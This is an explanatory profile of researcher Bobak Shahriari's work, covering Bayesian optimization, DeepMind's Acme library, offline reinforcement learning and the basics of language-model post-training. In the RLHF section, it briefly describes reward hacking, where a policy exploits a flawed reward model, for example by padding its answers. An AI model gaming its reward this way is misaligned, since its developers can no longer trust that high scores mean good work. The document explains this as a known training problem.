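# Bobak Shahriari: From Bayesian Optimization to Language Model Post-Training

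## Shahriari's career and the sources for it

Bobak Shahriari is a machine learning researcher who received his PhD from the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver in 2016 and later joined DeepMind, the artificial intelligence laboratory now called Google DeepMind. As a doctoral student he worked on Bayesian optimization, a way to find the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, using a probabilistic model to choose the next input to try. At DeepMind he worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score, and he helped write Acme, an open-source library for building such programs. Since 2024 his papers have mostly been about training language models from human feedback.

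Nearly everything on public record about this career comes from papers and from the databases that index them. The fullest dated list is dblp's *Bobak Shahriari*, a page in a computer science bibliography, which held 21 records from 2013 to 2025 when dblp updated it in February 2026. For the doctorate there is also the UBC library's entry for the thesis, *Practical Bayesian optimization with application to tuning machine learning algorithms* (2016). Between them they give most of this outline:

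| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2013 | First indexed paper, on Bayesian methods for choosing among uncertain options, with Matthew Hoffman and Nando de Freitas |
| June 2014 | First paper with Shahriari as first author |
| January 2016 | Review article on Bayesian optimization, with four co-authors |
| 8 September 2016 | UBC library makes the thesis available |
| November 2016 | Graduation from UBC |
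| September 2019 | First indexed DeepMind paper |
| June 2020 | Acme |
| March 2024 onward | Papers on language models, among them Gemma, BOND and PMPO |

### The doctorate and the move to DeepMind

Shahriari had two doctoral supervisors, Nando de Freitas and Alexandre Bouchard-Côté. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctoral advisors, lists both in its entry *Bobak Shahriari*. So do the author biographies at the end of *Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, the 2016 review Shahriari wrote with Kevin Swersky, Ziyu Wang, Ryan Adams and de Freitas. Both supervisors also wrote papers with him during his doctorate. Neither these sources nor the library's entry lists an earlier degree, so his education before the PhD remains unknown.

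The biographies also show that two of Shahriari's regular co-authors had joined Google DeepMind before he finished his thesis. In January 2016 he was still a student, working on techniques and software to make Bayesian optimization "more robust and broadly accessible". De Freitas had left UBC in 2013 and held posts at Oxford and Google DeepMind. Wang, whom de Freitas was supervising at Oxford, was also a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

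Shahriari still gave UBC's computer science department as his own address in a May 2016 paper on a different subject, written with Paul Tupper. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* covers rules that depend on two parts of an input being the same. Someone who learns to accept "AA" and "BB" and to reject "AB" will probably accept "ZZ" without having seen a Z before. Tupper and Shahriari gave a framework for proving that certain learning algorithms cannot generalize this way unless they train on virtually all possible inputs, and they demonstrated the failure with a neural network.

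The date of Shahriari's move to DeepMind is known only to fall between his thesis of September 2016 and *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, the DeepMind paper of September 2019. dblp lists one item from the years between, a 2017 journal article with Sebastián Domínguez and Nilima Nigam that applies Bayesian optimization to a problem in geometry. The article does little to narrow the range, since a journal can print a paper long after the work is finished. Hoffman, Wang and de Freitas, all co-authors from his UBC years, are also on the 2019 paper and on Acme, but this overlap is not evidence of who hired him or when.

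Shahriari's latest affiliation on record is Google DeepMind. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), by Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, lists that affiliation for all nine authors, including Shahriari. The paper is about fitting language models to the preferences of individual users. Barreto and colleagues posted the first version on 21 March 2025, published the paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that year, and revised the preprint on 19 February 2026. An affiliation line often reflects where an author did the work, so even the revised version is weak evidence of where Shahriari was in early 2026 and no evidence of where Shahriari was that December.

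### What the bibliographies can and cannot settle

The number of papers listed for Shahriari varies by index. dblp has 21 records, the CSAuthors page *Bobak Shahriari* gives "at least 19 papers", and ML Anthology's *Shahriari, Bobak* gives eight.

The indexes disagree mostly because they list different kinds and versions of papers. dblp lists a preprint and its conference version separately, so five works appear twice and its records cover at most sixteen distinct works. One of the five changed its title between versions. The 2024 preprint *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference* and the 2025 conference paper *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* have the same twelve authors and present the same method, PMPO. ML Anthology's eight entries for Shahriari are all conference or workshop papers. It omits Acme, which dblp lists as a preprint, and the 2016 review,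 which appeared in a journal.

The entries in dblp's list also change over time. A 2024 copy included the first technical report on Gemma, Google's family of open language models, with Shahriari among its many authors. The February 2026 copy omits that report and the one on Gemma 2, though CSAuthors lists the latter. Adding both reports to the sixteen gives at most eighteen works besides the thesis, which is probably the best count available.

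The preprint of *BOND* (2024), in which Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues train a model to match the best of several sampled answers, misspells Shahriari's name as "Shariari", so searching its text for the correct spelling finds nothing. dblp and ML Anthology both list the paper under the correct spelling.

How much of each joint paper was Shahriari's work is harder to establish. Machine learning papers usually put the person who did the most work first, and authors sometimes add a mark for equal contribution. Often there is no other evidence of who did what. Shahriari is first author of four papers:

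- *An Entropy Search Portfolio for Bayesian Optimization* (2014)
- *Taking the Human Out of the Loop* (2016)
- *Unbounded Bayesian Optimization via Regularization* (2016)
- *Revisiting Gaussian mixture critics in off-policy reinforcement learning* (2022)

He also shared the lead on *Acme: A Research Framework for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where his name comes second of twenty. The dblp bibliography lists names in order but omits marks of equal contribution, so it doesn't show shared roles like this one.

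Position means much less further down an author list, so for most of the DeepMind papers it is safe to say only that Shahriari was an author. He is seventh of twenty on BOND and third of twelve on PMPO, but those positions don't measure his share of the work. The order can also shift between versions of a paper. He is sixth on the preprint of *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) and seventh on the conference version, and he went from fifth to sixth on the reward features paper when Mark Rowland joined the list.

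### Basic ideas in the DeepMind work

The papers on reinforcement learning and on language models share a few terms, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a user asks a language model for a one-line summary of a news story, and the model can give only two responses, an accurate one and a vague one.

A **policy** is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action. When a robot meets a wall, its policy might give a probability of 0.7 to turning left and 0.3 to turning right. A language model is also a policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, which it builds one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the invented case, the policy starts with a probability of 0.5 for each summary.

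A **reward** is a number that scores an action or a response. For a chess program, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss will do. No such rule exists for the quality of a summary, and asking a person to score every response during training would be far too slow. Developers therefore train a **reward model**, a second model that learns from human preferences to give the scores. They show people pairs of responses, record which one each person prefers, and fit the scores to those choices. Barreto and colleagues describe the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for a prompt $x$ is

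$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. If the accurate summary has reward 1 and the vague one has reward 0, the formula predicts that people will choose the accurate one about 73% of the time. Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding ten to both would change no prediction.

The reward model in this form describes an average person. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. By the formula above, this split is a reward gap of only 0.04. A system that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while one that mixes the answers in proportion to their popularity disappoints every user about half the time.

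After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use **post-training** to make it follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Given the question "How long should I boil an egg?", a model trained only to predict text may well continue with more questions about eggs, because lists of questions are common on the web, but after post-training it answers the question. According to Sessa and colleagues, developers usually first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of instructions followed well, and finally apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (**RLHF**), in which the model learns to score well on a reward model. Post-training consists of the second and third steps.

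RLHF needs a fixed point of comparison, the **reference policy**. This is the model from which training starts, usually the one that has just learned to follow instructions. In the invented case it is the undecided model, with its even odds. To measure how far the trained policy has moved from the reference, researchers use the **KL divergence** (short for Kullback-Leibler), which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

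$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that training raises the probability of the accurate summary to 0.9. The divergence of the trained policy from the reference is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), while the divergence of the reference from the trained policy is about 0.51. The measure is not symmetric, so the choice of direction affects the result when researchers train one distribution to match another. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{policy})$, becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to something the target allows, so minimizing it makes the policy spread out to cover everything the target does. The backward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{target})$, has no such penalty for omissions, and a policy that minimizes it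 tends to concentrate on a few responses that have high probability under the target.

Standard RLHF puts these pieces into one objective. The training algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the price. With rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, a model that stays at even odds gets 0.5 on this objective. A model that always gives the accurate summary gets about 0.65, because the charge eats up part of its perfect reward. The best achievable value is about 0.72, for a model that gives the accurate summary 88% of the time.

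In general, each response's probability under the best policy is its probability under the reference multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. At $\beta = 5$ the accurate summary would rise only from 50% to 55%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it would pass 99.99%.

A weak KL penalty looks attractive here only because the example has a perfect reward model. Real reward models have flaws that a policy can exploit to score highly, which is called reward hacking. For instance, if a reward model overrates long answers, a policy trained with a weak KL penalty will learn to pad its answers. Training the policy can also erase abilities it learned from text prediction. Sessa and colleagues give both problems as reasons for keeping the trained policy close to the reference.

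## Doctoral research on Bayesian optimization

Before training a neural network, someone has to choose its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. Often the only way to learn how well the settings work is to train the network and measure its accuracy, which can take hours or days. Tuning hyperparameters was the main application of Shahriari's doctoral research. Bayesian optimization suits this task because it uses extra computation to choose each trial, so it needs fewer trials.

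### The Bayesian optimization loop

The method repeats four steps until the budget of trials runs out:

1. Fit a probabilistic model to the results of all trials so far.
2. Score possible inputs with an acquisition function, a formula that turns the model's predictions into a measure of how useful a trial would be.
3. Run a trial at the input with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data.

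The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The user supplies a prior mean $\mu_0(x)$, which is the prediction before any trials, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The common kernels shrink as the inputs get farther apart, so a trial gives a lot of information about nearby inputs and little about distant ones. After $n$ trials with results $y$, the prediction at a new input $x$ is a normal distribution with mean and variance

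$$\mu_n(x) = \mu_0(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K + s^2 I)^{-1}(y - m),$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K + s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds the covariances between $x$ and the inputs already tried, $K$ holds the covariances among those inputs, $m$ holds their prior means, and $s^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise.

Suppose the prior for a network's accuracy has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and a first, noise-free trial gives 80%. If the accuracy at another input has a correlation of 0.8 with the accuracy at the one tried, the prediction there rises to 78% and the standard deviation falls to 6 points. If the correlation is only 0.1, the prediction is 71% and the standard deviation is still about 9.95 points.

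The acquisition function has to balance inputs with high predictions against inputs about which the model knows little. Expected improvement, perhaps the most common choice, is the average amount by which a trial would beat a target $\tau$, usually the best result so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu_n(x)-\tau)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma_n(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_n(x)-\tau}{\sigma_n(x)},$$

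where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution.

Say that after several more trials the best accuracy is still 80%, and there are two candidates for the next one:

| Candidate | Predicted accuracy | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 80% | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 1 point | 84% | 1.08 points |
| B | 78% | 5 points | 34% | 1.15 points |

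B has a slightly higher expected improvement than A. B will probably turn out worse than the current best, but if it beats the current best, it could do so by a lot. If B's standard deviation were 4 points instead of 5, its expected improvement would be only 0.79, and the next trial would go to A.

### Finding the best option on a fixed budget

Sometimes the possible inputs form a list, such as 160 ready-made prediction models, and there is time to test only a few. Only the final recommendation counts, so a bad result before then does no harm beyond using up a trial. Statisticians call this best-arm identification, after the arms of a row of slot machines. Hoffman, Shahriari and de Freitas proposed a method for it called BayesGap in *Exploiting correlation and budget constraints in Bayesian multi-armed bandit optimization* (2013), and published the work at AISTATS, a conference on artificial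 intelligence and statistics, as *On correlation and budget constraints in model-based bandit optimization* (2014).

BayesGap extends an earlier algorithm, UGap, which treats every option as unrelated to the others and so has to try each of them at least once. BayesGap instead uses a Gaussian process, so a test of one option also changes the predictions for similar ones. From these predictions it calculates an upper bound $U_k$ and a lower bound $L_k$ on the value of each option $k$. It then computes a gap,

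$$B_k = \max_{i \neq k} U_i - L_k,$$

which is the most that recommending $k$ could cost if all the bounds hold. BayesGap picks out the option with the smallest gap and the strongest rival, meaning the other option with the highest upper bound. It tests whichever of these two has the wider bounds.

For example, let the bounds be 0.6 to 0.8 for option A, 0.4 to 0.9 for B and 0.3 to 0.5 for C. The gaps are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, so A is the leading option and B is its rival. BayesGap tests B next because B has the wider bounds. When the budget runs out, BayesGap recommends the leading option from the round with the smallest gap.

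Hoffman and colleagues tested this on 160 models from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The models came from five families, with various hyperparameters, and predicted a wine's quality score from 11 chemical measurements. Each test trained one model on a random tenth of the data and measured its error on another tenth. Over 100 runs of ten tests each, BayesGap and Thompson sampling gave the best recommendations. Thompson sampling draws one random function from the Bayesian model and tries the input where that function is highest. Expected improvement often got stuck on a model that was better than its neighbors but not the best overall, and UGap could not run because there were fewer tests than models.

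BayesGap had a clearer lead in a second experiment, where the task was to use 400 measurements to find the least congested of 357 traffic sensors on a California highway. It made the fewest errors, while Thompson sampling did poorly. Methods that modeled the correlation between sensors beat methods built for best-arm identification that ignored it. This is good evidence that modeling the correlation mattered more than the rule for picking tests.

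Hoffman and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the probability that BayesGap recommends a nearly best option. The proof assumes that every option is tested at least once, so it does not cover the wine experiment, which allowed only ten tests for 160 models. The width of the bounds also depends on how hard the problem is, which is unknown in advance, so BayesGap estimates it during the run. The guarantee is of about the same order as UGap's, but Hoffman and colleagues conjectured that a proof using all the information in BayesGap's model would give a much stronger one.

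### Combining several acquisition functions

In the example with candidates A and B, expected improvement chose B. An older acquisition function, probability of improvement, measures only the chance of beating the target and would choose A. Neither rule is better on every problem, and the better one can change during a single search. In 2011 Hoffman, Eric Brochu and de Freitas proposed running a portfolio of acquisition functions, each of which proposes an input, and favoring those whose past proposals gave good results. This can favor the wrong function, because an early success may be luck and a trial with a poor result may still have given useful information.

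In *An Entropy Search Portfolio for Bayesian Optimization*, Shahriari, Wang and colleagues (2014) chose the proposal that would reveal most about where the optimum is, regardless of past success. They measured this uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the optimum is at location $i$. With four equally likely locations, the entropy is 1.39. If a trial raised the probability of one location to 85% and lowered the others to 5% each, the entropy would fall to 0.59.

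The program estimates this effect by simulating the trial before running it. For each proposed input, it draws five possible results from the current model and adds each one, in turn, to the data. Each time, it draws 1,000 functions from the updated model, finds where each has its optimum, and calculates the entropy of those locations. It then runs the real trial on the proposed input with the lowest average entropy.

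Shahriari and colleagues used three acquisition functions (expected improvement, probability of improvement and Thompson sampling) on six problems, with 25 runs of each. The problems were two standard test functions, two sets of mining data and two simulated control tasks, one of them a walking robot. To test how poor strategies affected the portfolios, they also added nine that proposed inputs at random. On Hartmann 3, a test function with three inputs, the additions had almost no effect on the entropy method until it was within about six decimal places of the optimum. The 2011 portfolio performed much worse with them, because the random strategies did well early on and it kept favoring them.

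The entropy method was the best portfolio on five of the six problems, although its lead on one of the mining datasets was very small, and it was about level with random selection on the sixth. According to the abstract, it also "often" beat the best single acquisition function in the portfolio, but according to the discussion of the results, it did so clearly in two cases and marginally in a third.

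The simulations require a lot of computation. The program also averages over ten kernel settings, so with three acquisition functions each real trial requires 150,000 simulated functions. Shahriari and colleagues say that this slows the method by a constant factor and that the work is easy to spread over many processors. The added time is reasonable if a trial takes a day, but not if it takes a second.

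### Searching without fixed bounds

Standard Bayesian optimization needs a search region, usually a box with a minimum and maximum for each input. If the best input is outside the box, the search can't find it. Without the box, the acquisition function may have no maximum at any finite input, because the Gaussian process returns to its prior mean and full prior uncertainty far from all the trials. For example, with a prior mean of 70%, a standard deviation of 10 points and a target of 80%, expected improvement levels off at about 0.83 points for every distant input.

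Shahriari, Bouchard-Côté and de Freitas (2016), in *Unbounded Bayesian Optimization via Regularization*, made the target harder to beat as the distance from a center $\bar{x}$ grows. In the version that did best, the best result so far, $y^+$, is the target within a radius $R$ of the center, and beyond it the target is

$$\tau(x) = \left(1 + \left(\frac{\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert - R}{R}\right)^2\right) y^+.$$

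If the best accuracy so far is 80%, the target is 80.8% at a distance of $1.1R$ from the center and 100% at $1.5R$. Expected improvement therefore falls to zero far from the center, so it has a maximum for the search to find. Lowering the prior mean with distance has almost the same effect, and also works with Thompson sampling and other acquisition functions based on a Gaussian process. The user still supplies a box, but it only sets the center, the radius and the first few trials.

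The three researchers mainly compared the new method with standard expected improvement inside a fixed box, and with a simple alternative that doubles the box's volume at regular intervals. In one experiment they tuned four hyperparameters of two networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each run had 120 trials, with 25 runs for the simpler network and 20 for the convolutional one. Compared with the fixed box, the new method improved accuracy by over 20% on the simpler network and almost 10% on the convolutional one.

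These gains are partly due to the starting box, because the experiment was meant to find good settings well outside it. When the box contained the optimum of a test function, all the methods did about equally well. In a harder test, the box covered a fifth of each input's range, so its chance of containing the optimum was 0.8% with three inputs and less than 0.01% with six. Both methods that could search outside the box did better there than the one that could not. Doubling the box's volume did well, but fell behind the new method as the number of inputs grew.

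Shahriari and colleagues write that a practical tuning tool would still need to handle many inputs, model functions that vary smoothly in one region and sharply in another, and stop unpromising trials early. Shahriari's thesis, which brings the three methods together, ends with directions for future research that emphasize scalability and the amount of computation required. An exact Gaussian process accounts for much of that computation because its work grows with the cube of the number of trials, so ten times as many trials take about a thousand times as much computation.

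### The 2016 review

*Taking the Human Out of the Loop* is a 28-page survey in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal. Shahriari and his four co-authors start with a simple case, choosing among several drugs with unknown cure rates, and build up to Gaussian processes. They then compare the main acquisition functions, discuss software and practical problems, and summarize the theory and history. The applications they describe include website testing, robotics, sensor networks and tuning software, such as IBM's scheduling and planning program CPLEX, which has 76 parameters.

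The review mainly argues that the choice of statistical model often matters far more than the choice of acquisition function. The 2014 portfolio paper instead opens by stressing how much depends on the acquisition function. The two views are compatible, but the review gives good reasons to worry about the model first. A kernel has its own parameters, such as the distance over which the function changes, and fitting them to a handful of trials can go badly wrong. The review therefore recommends averaging over many plausible values.

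The review also describes two limitations. Proofs that the search converges assume that each round finds the exact maximum of the acquisition function, which is difficult to verify in practice. Gaussian processes also have trouble with inputs that matter only some of the time, such as an algorithm's settings, which matter only if the search selects that algorithm.

Later papers on Bayesian optimization routinely cite the review when they introduce the method, probably mainly because it covers the models, the acquisition functions and the history in one place. A paper about one improvement can define the problem in a sentence and refer readers to the review for the rest.

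### Software and current use

Shahriari and Hoffman also worked on *pybo*, a modular Python package for Bayesian optimization that lets users change the model or the acquisition function separately. All the methods compared in the paper on unbounded search ran in it. The code is in Hoffman's GitHub account. The evidence for Shahriari's part is that the preprint of the unbounded search paper (Shahriari, Bouchard-Côté and de Freitas, 2015) cites a 2014 workshop paper by Hoffman and Shahriari, *Modular mechanisms for Bayesian optimization*, as the reference for the package. The owner archived the code on 18 October 2024, so it is still available but read-only.

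Bayesian optimization is still used in science and engineering, especially where each trial is a slow simulation or experiment. *Bayesian Optimization of Laser-Wakefield Acceleration via Spectral Pulse Shaping* (2025) uses it to shape laser pulses that accelerate particles. Guo, Kansara and colleagues (2026) use it to design energy-absorbing materials in *Multi-fidelity Bayesian data-driven design of energy absorbing spinodoid cellular structures*.

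### Papers on geometry and identity rules

*A combined finite element and Bayesian optimization framework for shape optimization* (Dominguez, Nigam and Shahriari, 2017) applied Bayesian optimization to the old question of which polygon, for a given area and number of sides, has the smallest first Dirichlet eigenvalue. This eigenvalue determines the lowest note of a drum of that shape. George Pólya and Gábor Szegő conjectured that the answer is always the regular polygon, but mathematicians had proved this only for triangles and quadrilaterals.

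The problem suits Bayesian optimization because it has few inputs and a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate. Six numbers describe a pentagon once its area and position are fixed, and finding the eigenvalue requires the finite element method, which divides the shape into small pieces. Dominguez and colleagues used Bayesian optimization to choose each new shape to evaluate. The search found the known answers for three and four sides, and for five it gave what they call "compelling numerical evidence" that the regular pentagon is optimal.

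A search of this kind can support the conjecture but cannot prove it, since it tries only finitely many shapes. In *The Pólya–Szegő conjecture for convex polygons with many sides* (September 2026), Cheng, Gui and colleagues proved it for convex polygons with sufficiently many sides, but their proof does not cover the pentagon. For five and six sides, they cite a computer-assisted proof that the regular polygon does better than every shape close to it, which leaves open whether a very different shape could do better still.

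Tupper and Shahriari's 2016 paper on identity rules is unrelated to Bayesian optimization. Its central theorem is about symmetry. Suppose the training words for the matching-letters rule never have Y or Z as the second letter. Swapping Y and Z in that position then leaves the training data unchanged. If the learning algorithm also treats the two letters alike, it must give "YY" and "YZ" the same score, so it cannot have learned the rule.

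Tupper and Shahriari checked this on neural networks with one to three hidden layers. The training set had 24 matching words, from "AA" to "XX", and 48 mismatched ones. When each letter had its own input unit, the networks' average scores over 40 runs were near 1 for "AA" but only about 0.3 for "YY" and "ZZ", no higher than for mismatched words such as "YZ". Extra layers made no difference. The theorem does not apply to an algorithm that compares the two letters directly. Tupper and Shahriari also mention that sharing weights between connections, as convolutional networks do, is one way to improve performance on such tasks.

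## Reinforcement learning software and algorithms at DeepMind

By 2020, reinforcement learning agents had become hard to build and reproduce. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and learns from the results. The best agents combined many separately published techniques. They also needed huge amounts of data, which they had to generate by acting, so researchers ran many copies of a game or simulator at once. Expanding a prototype from one process to many often meant rewriting the agent. DeepMind released Acme on 1 June 2020 so that researchers could write an agent once and run it at either scale.

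### How Acme works

Hoffman, Shahriari and colleagues (2020), in *Acme*, divided an agent into parts with narrow jobs. Suppose the agent is learning to make a simulated human figure run. One piece of experience goes through the library like this:

1. The environment loop gives the actor the latest observation, such as the positions and speeds of the figure's joints.
2. The actor uses the policy to choose an action. The loop passes the action to the simulator, which returns a reward, a new observation and a signal if the episode is over.
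3. The actor sends the action and its result to an adder, which packs them into the form that the learning algorithm needs.
4. Reverb, a data store that DeepMind released with Acme, holds the packed items in memory.
5. The learner draws a batch of items from Reverb and uses it to adjust the weights of the neural networks.
6. The actor fetches the new weights from the learner, and the updated policy chooses later actions.

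The adder can store single steps, several steps together or whole episodes. For example, an adder that combines three steps and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step would turn rewards of 1, 0 and 2 into a total of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. It would store this total with the first observation, the first action and the observation after the third step. Reverb can supply items in order of arrival, at random or by priority, so the same store suits many algorithms.

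In a small experiment, all these parts take turns running in one process. In a large one, the learner, Reverb and each of many actors run in separate processes, and every actor has its own copy of the simulator. A companion tool called Launchpad connects these processes and makes a request to another machine look like an ordinary function call, so the code for acting and learning stays the same. The first release included only the single-process agents, which students and researchers mostly used.

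The learner and the actors run as separate processes, so one can outpace the other. If the learner runs too fast, it trains repeatedly on old data, and if the actors run too fast, much of their data goes unused. Reverb therefore has a rate limiter, which makes whichever side is ahead wait for the other. By default, Acme's version of D4PG, an algorithm for controlling continuous movements, draws 32 items for each new one stored. With batches of 256 items, the learner makes one update for every eight steps the actors take.

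The scaling experiments ran D4PG with different numbers of actors. On the running task, one, two and four actors reached nearly the same score after the same number of steps, but with four actors the agent learned in less than half the time, according to the announcement, DeepMind's *Acme* (2020). The time savings were larger when the agent learned from images, which take longer to generate. Among the tasks Hoffman and colleagues highlighted for learning from joint positions and speeds, the scores differed only on a very hard one, in which an arm must fetch a ball.

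Hoffman and colleagues also varied the ratio of learning to acting, with four actors and ten runs per setting. On the human-figure tasks, 32 samples per new item worked best in the long run. At a ratio of 128, agents learned fastest at first but settled on a worse solution, and at 512 learning was unstable. On a simple two-link pendulum task, higher ratios were always better. Turning the limiter off gave about the same results as a ratio of 32, because four actors happened to produce data at a suitable speed. The limiter is therefore most useful for keeping results comparable between computers of different speeds.

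### The two versions of the Acme paper

The June 2020 paper has 20 authors and marks four of them as equal contributors: Hoffman, Shahriari, John Aslanides and Gabriel Barth-Maron. The September 2022 revision has 39 authors, including 16 from Google Research's Brain team, which was then separate from DeepMind. Several of the new authors, including Robert Dadashi and Léonard Hussenot, later worked with Shahriari on BOND.

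In the revision, an asterisk now means "core contributor" and a dagger means "original author". Seven people have the asterisk, and only Hoffman and Shahriari have both.

The revision also has a section on who did what, which is unusual for Shahriari's joint papers. In it, Hoffman and colleagues credit the four original authors with jointly designing and writing the first version, which was based heavily on a prototype by Barth-Maron. Shahriari implemented the library's version of MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimization), an algorithm that PMPO later built on, and was "heavily involved in core agent design". Shahriari also coordinated experiments for the paper, although Hussenot led that work for the second version. Hoffman and Shahriari later moved the library toward JAX, Google's software for numerical computing, and helped maintain it.

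The main addition to the design was the builder, by Nikola Momchev of the Brain team. A builder specifies how to make all of an agent's parts. A user supplies a builder, an environment and a neural network design, and Acme assembles the experiment in one process or across many. The revision also added more algorithms for imitating demonstrations and for learning from fixed datasets.

In a new speed test, Hoffman and colleagues changed only the hardware that ran the learner. They trained an agent on the video game Pong with 256 actors, twice on each machine. The smallest setup of Google's TPU v2 chips was 1.7 times as fast as an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, and a larger one was 5.6 times as fast, with the same final scores. They had enlarged the neural network to make sure the learner was the bottleneck, so an agent with a small network would probably speed up less.

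Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded a change to Acme's code on 16 February 2026 and listed the repository as not archived, meaning it was still open to changes. It had 3,919 stars (users' bookmarks), 527 copies made by other users and 94 open issues. One recent change is weak evidence of active development. According to the project's front page on GitHub, Acme is a research framework that DeepMind's researchers use every day, and "things may break occasionally". That text is undated, so it may not describe current use.

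### Learning from recorded behavior

Some tasks give no reward until the agent has completed a long series of correct actions, so an agent that starts by acting at random may never earn one. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues introduced R2D3, an agent that trains on a mixture of demonstrations and its own experience. They built eight tasks of this kind, in which the agent also saw only part of its surroundings and started from widely varying conditions. R2D3 solved several that other leading methods had not solved even once after tens of billions of steps.

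Critic Regularized Regression (CRR) learns only from recorded data. This is useful in areas such as health care and robotics, which have large records of past decisions but where letting an untrained program experiment would be dangerous or expensive. Setting up this kind of learning in Acme only requires removing the actor and giving the learner a fixed dataset. However, most algorithms do badly when they learn from a fixed dataset because of how they train the critic.

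A critic is a neural network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted sum of future rewards expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ toward $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $r$ is the recorded reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ an action the policy would choose there. If $a'$ never appears in the recordings, the critic's estimate for it may be far too high. The policy then learns to prefer that action, and without new experience nothing corrects the mistake.

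Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, avoided this by training the policy only to imitate actions in the dataset $\mathcal{B}$, with a weight $f$ on each one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[f(s,a)\,\log \pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

If every weight is 1, this is behavior cloning, which copies good and bad actions alike. CRR instead bases the weight on the action's estimated advantage, meaning how much better the critic rates it than the average of $m$ actions $a^1,\dots,a^m$ drawn from the current policy:

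$$\hat{A}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} Q(s,a^j).$$

The binary version of CRR gives an action a weight of 1 if its advantage is positive and 0 otherwise. The exponential version uses the weight $f = e^{\hat{A}(s,a)/\beta}$, capped at 20. The binary max version keeps an action only if its estimated value is higher than that of the best of the $m$ sampled actions.

For example, suppose three actions sampled from the policy have estimated values of 4, 5 and 6, so that their average is 5. With $\beta = 1$, the weights on three recorded actions would be:

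| Value of recorded action | Advantage | Binary | Binary max | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7.39 |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

The exponential version has nearly the same form as the best policy under the RLHF objective, with the behavior in the dataset as the reference policy and the critic's estimate in place of the reward. A very large $\beta$ makes all the weights equal, which reduces CRR to behavior cloning.

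Some earlier methods weighted actions by the returns that followed them, which can reward luck. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The first pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, while the second always pays 0.9. Two-thirds of the recorded plays are on the first machine, so the average payout is about 0.63. A filter that keeps only plays with above-average payouts retains the winning half of the plays on the first machine and all the plays on the second. These two groups are the same size, so the policy learns to play each machine half the time. An accurate critic estimates the machines' values as 0.5 and 0.9, so the binary rule, starting from a policy that matches the data, drops every play on the first machine.

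Wang and colleagues tested CRR on simulated control tasks against behavior cloning, D4PG and two methods designed for fixed datasets, BCQ and ABM. These are the average scores on four tasks (higher is better, and they did not run BCQ on the last two):

| Task | Behavior cloning | D4PG | BCQ | ABM | CRR exponential | CRR binary | CRR binary max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 417 | 939 | 748 | 846 | 901 | 936 | 951 |
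| Human figure, running | 382 | 1 | 22 | 302 | 586 | 412 | 226 |
| Human figure, corridor | 220 | 4 | – | 64 | 918 | 484 | 245 |
| Rodent, maze | 343 | 53 | – | 478 | 459 | 464 | 457 |

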